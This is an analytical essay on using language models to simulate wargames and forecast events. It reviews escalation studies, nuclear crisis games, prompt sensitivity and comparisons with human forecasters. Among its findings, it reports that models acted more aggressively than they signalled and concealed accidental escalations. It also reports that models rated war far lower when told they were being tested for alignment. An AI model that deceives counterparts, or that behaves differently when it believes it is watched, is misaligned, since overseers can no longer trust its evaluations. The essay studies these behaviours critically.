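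The main limitation is that no human team played Russia, so the game tested whether the model's moves were plausible, not whether people would have chosen them. That is an easier test, because many different moves can be plausible in the same situation. The reviewers also knew they were judging an AI. A harder test would mix the model's moves with those of human specialists playing Russia and ask reviewers to rate them without knowing which were which.

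### The newest models have mostly played alone

No one seems to have published a replication of the Taiwan game or the student simulations with models from late 2026. Most recent work has no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, three models played nuclear crises against each other. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 games in which eight models bargained over Greenland. It has no direct human baseline, and it recommends having people play the same roles with the same eight actions as the strongest next test.

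Any such test has to account for how sensitive the models are to wording. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The models saw every combination of five factors, each either high or low: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and cost. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values.

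If human players averaged 20 on the same questions, the models would match them without the extra sentence and look far too peaceful with it. The models would need the sentence to match players who averaged 7. The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. A researcher who tried several prompts and kept the one closest to the human average could end up with a model that gave these factors quite different weight than people do.

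In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, models' answers often changed from one run to the next, and the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. The student simulations compared only one set of choices per model, and each George Mason game used a single run of its model, so some of the differences in their results may be due to chance.

### How often would two human teams agree?

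A score of 54% sounds mediocre, but it could be close to the best possible. Suppose 60% of student groups would choose the first of five options, 20% the second, 10% the third and 5% each of the others. The chance that two groups agree is the sum of the squared shares:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415

| Who is compared with a student group | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A random choice among the five options | 20% |
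| A second student group | 42% |
| A model that always gives the most common choice | 60% |

On these figures, a model that scored 54% would agree with a student group more often than another student group would. If 95% of groups chose the same option, two groups would agree about 90% of the time, far more often than the model did. Solopova and colleagues had only one group for each actor, so their data can't show how often two groups would agree.

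The example also shows that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still not behave like them. The model with 60% agreement never makes the choices that the other 40% of groups would make. This homogenisation is especially unhelpful in crisis planning, where an analyst may be most interested in the government that does something unusual. Comparing the full distribution of choices would reveal the problem, but that requires many groups to play the same game, which is why Lamparth and colleagues' 48 teams are valuable.

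The 48 teams of experts are only stand-ins for a president's advisers. Students are further from power, and the former officials at George Mason are probably closer, but that council had only nine members. Both George Mason games also relied on outsiders' ideas of a rival, since Americans played China and reviewers judged the simulated Russia by their own understanding of the Kremlin. A model could match all these people perfectly and share their misconceptions.

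Games also change how people behave. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that players bring biases from their careers, that their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and that games push people towards action more than real life does. If so, a simulation tuned to match players would overstate how much governments act. The models in the Taiwan game already chose more actions than the experts did.

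Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and argues that even a model that mirrored human play wouldn't capture how weird people are. This is a fair criticism of models that always make the most common choice, but it is less convincing as a claim about all models. A large enough set of human games would include some of the weird choices, and researchers could check whether a model makes them about as often as people do.

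Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or policy without a safety case that others can audit, and that ordinary benchmarks can't provide one. Many human wargames would probably fail a similar standard. But their organisers usually know they have only seen a handful of people play once, whereas a thousand simulated games can look like strong evidence even if they all repeat the same mistake.

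Lamparth and colleagues surveyed their players' backgrounds, so they could test how much the choice of human benchmark matters. They could compare teams of mostly military officers with teams of mostly academics, and GPT-4 with both. If the two kinds of team differed more from each other than either did from GPT-4, an analyst would have to decide which people a model should imitate before asking how well it does so.

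## What does escalation between simulated leaders tell us about real leaders?

In most published crisis games, language models play every side. Rivera and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played eight invented countries, each with a history and objectives, for 14 simulated days. Every day it chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A model then updated the description of the world for the next day. The games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and Rivera and colleagues ran them ten times with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

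According to the summary of the study in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Arms races were common, and jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. In rare cases, a simulated country used nuclear weapons. A policy brief on the study from Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, takes its idea of escalation from the strategist Herman Kahn, who described a competition in risk-taking in which each side is restrained by fear that the other will overreact. It is unclear whether anything restrains simulated leaders in the same way.

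### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army.

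On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

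The models often acted differently from their signals. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the range its actions exceeded its signals 70% of the time. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation in its 14 games.

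| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum.

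### What the 95% counts

Payne reports that in 20 of the 21 games (95%), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In 20 games as well, at least one side reached the level he calls tactical nuclear use. The only game that did not reach that level was GPT-5.2's against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

Accounts of the study differ because they cite different results. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses the first in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne. League and Dawson cite only the second. Panda and Reddie cite both, but they describe the first as signalling by at least one side, which actually happened in every game.

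The second figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon. It includes every action with a value of 450 or more, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are only threats to destroy cities. Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. If those were three separate games and nobody used a weapon later in any of them, actual use would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%. Some of the use may also have been accidental, since an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a limited strike.

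Nuclear use can also occur in a large share of games even when the models rarely choose it. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had a 10% chance of being nuclear use, 96% of games would include at least one. Excluding the last turn of each game, the models made about 616 choices, and Payne counts 28 of those, fewer than 5%, at 450 or above. More choices at that level came on final turns, including some strikes by a side that was about to lose.

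### Deadlines and concessions

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory when time ran out won. The other nine were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. Its opponents sometimes noted its record of empty threats just before it struck. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions was nearly the same with or without a deadline.

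The deadline may not be the only cause, because these games also used different scenarios. In one, the players read that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat would destroy their regime and that they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He writes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nothing enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but the nine open-ended games he lists don't include that scenario.

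The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and concludes that no model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. But the mildest action they chose, 45 times, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. That is a withdrawal if the side had already advanced, but no concession at all if it hadn't moved yet, as when Claude opened one game with it. The finding therefore depends partly on Payne's decision not to count this action as a concession.

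The rules also gave the models little reason to concede. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession might spare a side's forces, but it could not secure anything from the opponent. In 1962, by contrast, Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade. The scoring even favoured crossing the nuclear threshold, because threats to destroy cities earned their full territorial value only after either side had reached the tactical nuclear level. The models did not receive these formulas, but they did receive the results of earlier turns.

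### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to tolerate defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and the private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training text.

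Researchers could test this by keeping the game the same and changing which texts the model is likely to draw on. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, came close by changing the language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. In the prompt, the nuclear-armed country's leaders expected to win, a nuclear launch would win immediately and the enemy couldn't retaliate. In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but in none in Japanese.

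The language Claude Sonnet reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when Touchent told it to reason in English and 37% of the time when he told it to reason in Japanese. This fits the idea that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and the difference could also arise because post-training works differently in different languages. Four of the nine models launched at least 83% of the time in every language and version. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched 53% of the time in English and 100% of the time in French.

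Reading about threats doesn't make models choose nuclear weapons in every setting. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, eight models answered one-off questions about crises, and two of the five answers available were a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Random picks would have been one of those two 40% of the time. The models chose them 8% to 23% of the time, and nearly all of those choices were threats.

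League and Dawson, of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect that the game's objectives cause the escalation instead. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

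*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the structure of a game matters. In the basic game, two players repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends at the first attack. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times, 20 with each of four models.

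| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 43% |

A known end point removes the reason for restraint. In the tenth and final period there is no future peace to protect, so both players should attack. If both expect that, restraint in the ninth period gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Some of the models worked through this argument explicitly before attacking. Anthropic's Sonnet never started a war in the basic game but always ended up in one when it knew how long the game would last. Its training was the same in both versions, so knowing the length must have caused the change.

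Models behave differently under the same rules, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. Across all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33% of Sonnet's. In one of Payne's scenarios, a test of leadership within an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling.

Fixed menus could also encourage escalation by suggesting a nuclear strike to a player that wouldn't otherwise have considered one. But the mix of options can't explain Payne's results by itself. Of his 30 actions, eight (27%) were concessions and six (20%) were the most severe actions, with values of 450 or more. Random choices would have produced each type at those rates, but the models never made a concession and seldom chose the most severe actions. The lack of an option to offer a trade may matter more. Free-form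 moves would allow trades, but someone would then have to decide what each move does, which introduces another source of bias.

Post-training probably reduces escalation overall. In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not learned from human ratings. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained only to predict text may continue a war story without pursuing its country's objectives. Payne suspects that learning from ratings also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games and its attempts to limit its strikes to military targets, though he can't prove this without access to OpenAI's training. Panda and Reddie reverse his hypothesis, describing it as an account of how such training produces escalation. Researchers could test Payne's hypothesis by playing the same game with versions of an open model saved at each stage of training.

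### Why a few runs can't settle it

League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with three set-ups and only a few runs of each. If a set-up led to no nuclear use in three runs, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, so the difference between their second and third set-ups might be partly luck.

More runs of the same three set-ups would fix that problem, but they wouldn't explain the difference from Payne's results. Unlike Payne's games, these had free-form moves and let the models choose their own goals. Even if a thousand runs confirmed that they escalated less, we wouldn't know which change was responsible. The explanations also overlap, since an objective may make a model try to win, while the model may have learned from its training text to use nuclear threats to do it.

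League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, which would vary both the moves and the goals:

| | Model sets its own goals | Game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson's first two set-ups | League and Dawson's third set-up |
| Menu of moves | Not yet tested | Closest to Payne's game |

If the true rates of nuclear use in two of these cells were 20% and 50%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 40 games per cell, or 160 across all four. That is a manageable number for a simulation, and League and Dawson estimate a few hundred runs. The experiment would separate the effects of goals from those of menus, but testing the influence of training text or post-training would also require different models or languages.

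### Calmer settings and different wording

Elbaum and Panter showed that a user can easily change the amount of escalation. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game ten times for each set-up, using one small model, Mistral 7B. The game scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Set-up | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
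| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model first considers how to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model first considers how to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The original set-up produced about six nuclear actions across its ten games, and the prompt about de-escalation produced none. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, so telling the models to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving them advice about it.

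Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that prompting can make an adviser's recommendations calmer, at least with this model, although they didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. But if a real government would escalate, a prompt that calms its simulated version makes the forecast worse. Because fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the escalation score, it's also hard to treat any one score as a prediction.

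Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much free-form advice varies when the crisis stays the same. A program scored how similar each pair of recommendations was in meaning. For a set of 20, which contains 190 pairs, the measure is:

inconsistency = 1 − average similarity across all pairs

To interpret the inconsistency scores, the researchers altered ordinary answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They chose 0.25 as a conservative threshold for a real difference in meaning. All five models gave clearly inconsistent advice at the default temperature of 1, and the four OpenAI models still did so at a temperature of 0.2.

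In one pair of GPT-4's answers, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and the second recommended spending $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences. The pair scored 0.73, yet both also proposed going to the UN. A high score therefore doesn't mean one answer was peaceful and the other warlike.

With the randomness turned off, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning varied the advice about as much as a temperature of 0.2 did. At the default temperature, randomness had a larger effect than wording. But randomness is easier to deal with, because researchers can run the game many times and report how often each result occurs. Repeating one wording won't show whether another would give different results, so researchers have to vary the wording too.

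Newer models are still inconsistent on multiple-choice questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers about as often. Sentences that raised the stakes and mentioned a nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea, which could reflect real differences between states or just North Korea's reputation in the training text.

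### Data about models or about people

Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide data about models, not people. They regard a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, so replacing the humans removes the subject of the study. Payne agrees that the games reveal a "machine psychology", but he also thinks they could help analysts explore how crises develop, provided researchers calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning.

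Payne's evidence that the models resemble humans is mostly that they reason like theorists of international relations. They take credibility into account, exploit windows of opportunity and underestimate their opponents. But the models were trained on those theorists' work, and the prompts contained some of the theory. In every relevant game, players reasoned that the opportunity might not come again, which Payne counts as support for a theory about rising and declining powers. In one of the passages he quotes, however, Claude attributes that idea to the scenario's instructions.

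League and Dawson suggest comparing the models with mathematically optimal play, history, and human play. Optimal play would show whether a model is a good strategist but not whether it resembles a person. History is a problematic benchmark because models can recall it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. Human play is the most direct test, although players don't face the fear that Payne thinks restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

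To compare people with the models in Payne's game, researchers would need human teams to play the same scenarios under the same rules, some with a deadline and some without. If people also became much more willing to use nuclear weapons near a deadline, GPT-5.2's change would look less like a quirk of one model. If people admitted to accidents or offered concessions, researchers would have found specific ways the models are poor stand-ins. A similar change near the deadline would matter more than a similar overall rate of nuclear use, because the overall rate depends heavily on the scenarios.

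Researchers can use real crises to check how models behave at the lower levels of escalation. Political scientists have compiled records of many international crises and military disputes, and the benchmark's scenarios draw on two such collections. Researchers could compare how often real and simulated governments threatened force, used it or backed down. They would need to disguise the cases or use ones from after the models' training, so that the models couldn't recall the outcomes. A model that never backed down in crises where real governments often did would fail this test, and researchers wouldn't need to examine its decisions about nuclear war to find that out.

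There is almost no data on the highest levels of escalation. Suppose there have been 20 serious crises between nuclear powers, none of which led to nuclear use. If the true chance were 50% per crisis, this record would be nearly impossible. If it were 10%, the record would occur about 12% of the time, and if it were 1%, about 82%. The record is therefore evidence against a simulation in which most such crises turn nuclear, provided that the simulated crises resemble the real ones. But it does little to distinguish a simulation that gives a 1% chance from one that gives 10%, a difference that would matter enormously to a government. Payne adds that the record may look reassuring only because the world has been lucky so far.

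Calibrating the models on lesser crises would not close this gap, because people may behave differently once nuclear use is a real possibility. Simulated leaders are more useful for finding possibilities that analysts can then test on people. For example, Payne's games suggest that a long record of restraint can lead an opponent to dismiss a threat that is now serious. Analysts could have human teams play out that situation without relying on the models' estimate of how often it would happen. Chupilkin likewise offers his own games as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of how states behave.

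## Does simulating the actors forecast events better than asking for a forecast?

Suppose a shipping company wants to know whether a port's dockworkers will strike next month. It could have a language model play the union, the employers and the government, run the negotiation 100 times and count how many runs end in a strike. Or it could give the model the latest news and the port's history of disputes, and ask for the probability of a strike.

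A model can make a direct forecast without imitating any of the people involved. If three of the last 20 union negotiations led to strikes, it can start from 15% and adjust for anything unusual this time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives its own models a prompt of this kind. Metaculus tells them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could come about. It also tells them to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time.

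Good imitations don't guarantee a good forecast either. A simulation with perfect copies of the union and the employers could still predict a strike that never happens, if a court bans the strike and the simulation left out the court.

A forecast only has to be accurate, so a forecaster can use any method. Recht points out that predicting an election doesn't require talking to people, and that many experts think presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency are enough. He considers language models excellent at prediction, and thinks the academic disagreements are entirely over whether they can measure what people think. A simulation that fails to measure opinion might therefore still be useful for forecasting, but it has to produce better forecasts than asking the model directly.

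### Students against game theorists

Researchers compared acting out a conflict with thinking about it long before language models existed. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played the managers of its future competitors. The executives ignored the result because it was so far from what they expected, but the market then behaved much as the role-play had indicated. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) similarly describes senior American officers who role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail. The president still chose a limited campaign, which failed.

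Such successes are easy to pick out afterwards, so Green ran a systematic comparison, building on earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School. Everyone received the same description of a real conflict and the same list of possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, predicted the decision using their own judgement. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, also made predictions. Other participants, again mostly students, each received a role and acted out the conflict in groups, usually for an hour or less. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

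*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined five of the original conflicts with three new ones. The table shows how often each method's forecast matched the decision the real parties made.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
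| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's deal with supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
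| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-playing did best in all eight conflicts. Combining the role-playing groups helped further, because their most common decision was right in seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess how accurate each method was, the typical guess was 40% for role-playing and 50% for game theorists, the reverse of the actual order.

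The advantage of role-playing seems to come from the interaction. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduates and 103 younger students considered how each party would see the situation and then predicted the decision. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the younger students 33%, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. In a negotiation, each offer depends on the reply to the previous one, which is hard to work through alone. Structured comparison with similar past conflicts also improves on unaided judgement. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that forecasters who used it were right 45% of the time.

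Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green acknowledges that he can't show they are typical. He also wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, when it was easier to know what belonged on them. That may have made all the methods look better than they would in practice, but it doesn't obviously explain why role-playing did best.

The results are stronger evidence against game theorists' forecasts than against game theory itself, because the experts were unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study, and apparently didn't build formal models. Critics also suggested that some conflicts suit game theory better than others. Green chose the three new conflicts to address this objection. The game theorists did better on them, averaging 39%, but role-playing averaged 63%.

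Green left out one of the original conflicts, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. It was the only conflict in which the game theorists did better than the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Armstrong had argued for excluding it because the board members didn't interact with an opposing party. That argument is reasonable, and the exclusion hardly matters, since including the case would change the averages only to 37% and 63%.

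A bigger concern is that nearly all this evidence comes from two researchers who favour the method. About three-quarters of the role-plays in Green's first study came from experiments by Armstrong and his colleagues. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the study's biases favoured game theory, so role-playing's true advantage was probably larger. An independent replication would be more convincing.

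### Could models play the roles?

No one seems to have published a rerun of these experiments with language models as the role-players. The original conflicts would be a poor test now, because Green's papers report what the real parties decided and a model may have been trained on them. Green recommended using conflicts that are still unresolved, which would also keep their outcomes out of the training data.

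The human results suggest running such a test with separate agents that have different information and must respond to each other, which would be closer to role-playing. When one model writes every part in a single text, as in the Taiwan game, it may be doing something more like role thinking.

However, simulated agents may be weakest when they interact. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) examined models playing the participants in operations management experiments. The models were more reliable when a role required them to respond directly to information about payoffs than when they had to interpret what other agents did or said. One agent that sent confusing signals could also worsen the other agents' decisions.

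Running a simulation many times also may not help as much as combining human groups did. Green's groups contained different people, so their mistakes partly cancelled out, whereas repeated runs of one model share the same biases.

### Two synthetic forecasts of the 2026 midterms

Elections are a simpler test because voters don't negotiate with each other. Verasight simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive US Senate races. It drew them from a detailed model of the electorate, calibrated to the 2024 election result and to Pew's figures on party membership. It then had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, estimate how likely each voter was to choose each candidate. Verasight finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election.

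It then compared them with the two-party margin, the gap between the Democrat and the Republican when only their votes count. The misses of 8.3 points for the synthetic forecasts and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day are root mean square errors:

RMSE = √(average of the squared errors)

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large misses extra weight because it squares each miss before averaging. If four forecasts miss by 2, 2, 2 and 10 points, the average miss is 4 points, but the RMSE is √(112 ÷ 4), or about 5.3.

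An RMSE can be split into a lean towards one party, which affects all the races, and the errors that remain once that lean is removed:

RMSE² = average lean² + remaining error²

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Remaining error | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

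About two-thirds of the difference between the squared errors comes from the synthetic forecasts' larger Republican lean. The fourteen races provide little evidence about that lean because they all took place on the same day in the same national mood. In a year when Republicans did unexpectedly well, the same lean could have made the synthetic forecasts look better than the polls. The difference in remaining error and the difference of one correctly predicted winner are both small enough to be luck.

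The lean may partly reflect calibration to 2024, when Republicans did well. The simulation was least accurate for people without a firm attachment to a party, namely the young, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. The simulated voters also understated differences between demographic groups but mostly got the direction right.

The result is good for Verasight's business, and the company used preliminary vote counts from two days after the election. But the forecasts were fixed in advance, so the election outcome could not leak into them and no one could adjust them afterward.

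Real polls also varied widely in accuracy. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson. These are ordinary averages for different races at a later date, so they aren't directly comparable with Verasight's figures, but they show that the difference between pollsters can be larger than the gap Verasight found between synthetic forecasts and polling averages.

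A second synthetic forecast erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters in the elections to the House of Representatives. They gave the simulated voters biographies and memories of major events, showed news to some of them, and took the voters step by step through deciding whether to vote and for whom. The simulation produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The paper lists leftward bias among the method's persistent problems.

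The simulation's forecast looked better after the election. Ten days after the vote, Morris (2026) wrote in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points. If that figure holds, the simulation overstated their lead by about 5 points and the polling average understated it by about 5, so half of the simulation's apparent bias would be error in the polls. This is only one result, though, and Morris's own final poll with Verasight came closer than either, with a Democratic lead of 12 points.

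Direct forecasting doesn't require simulating voters, but in one informal test it also seems to have depended on polls of real ones. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) had ten chatbots read polls and betting markets two weeks before the election and predict who would control Congress. All ten correctly chose the Democrats for both chambers. Without those sources, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

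A better test of simulation would be to ask GPT-6-sol directly for the margin in each of Verasight's 14 races, on the same date and with the same information. If it missed by less than 8.3 points, simulating 14,000 voters would have made the forecast worse.

### How good direct forecasts have become

Direct forecasting is hard to beat, because the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated automatically from data such as share prices, and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems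 from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity slightly later, in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

The comparison is indirect, however. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the first group answered none of the same questions as the newest models, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a human score that is no longer updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

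The market questions have another weakness. Forecasters receive the market's price with each question, so a system could do very well by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters scored worse than that price and none clearly beat it.

Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving its professional forecasters and AI "bots" the same questions in the same season, and it hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of top bots against a team of professionals. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

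| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still had an edge as individuals, with four of the ten beating every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, to −12.1 with all 274, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

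The leading systems use several models, but they don't appear to simulate the participants in events. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. The winner of Metaculus's spring tournament ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Developers competing for accuracy have a strong incentive to add simulated actors if doing so improves their forecasts, but they may not have tried it, and the public descriptions of their systems are brief.

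Direct forecasting is less proven on conditional questions, meaning questions about what would happen if something changed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier found AI systems did significantly worse on these questions. Experts Alexander spoke to believe the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters.

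Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a government what effect its action would have. Suppose a port is more likely to have a strike in years when the government appoints a mediator. That could be because governments appoint mediators when talks are already going badly, and the mediator might make a strike less likely. To isolate the mediator's effect, a researcher can simulate the talks with and without one, keeping everything else the same, but this only shows the effect on the simulated negotiators.

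Nobody can replay the talks in real life to see who was right, so the institute is testing forecasts on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and observe the effect. The same method could show whether, at least within the game, simulating the players predicts the effect of a change better than a direct forecast does.

### The missing comparison

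Hardly any research compares simulated actors with a direct forecast on the same questions once the outcomes are known. The closest evidence comes from two studies of institutions, and neither found a benefit from simulating the interaction. In GPS-BENCH, one model considering all the actors together did better than separate agents that exchanged messages. In the other study, discussion made a simulated US interest-rate committee no more accurate. Among Green's students, by contrast, interaction appeared to be what improved the forecasts.

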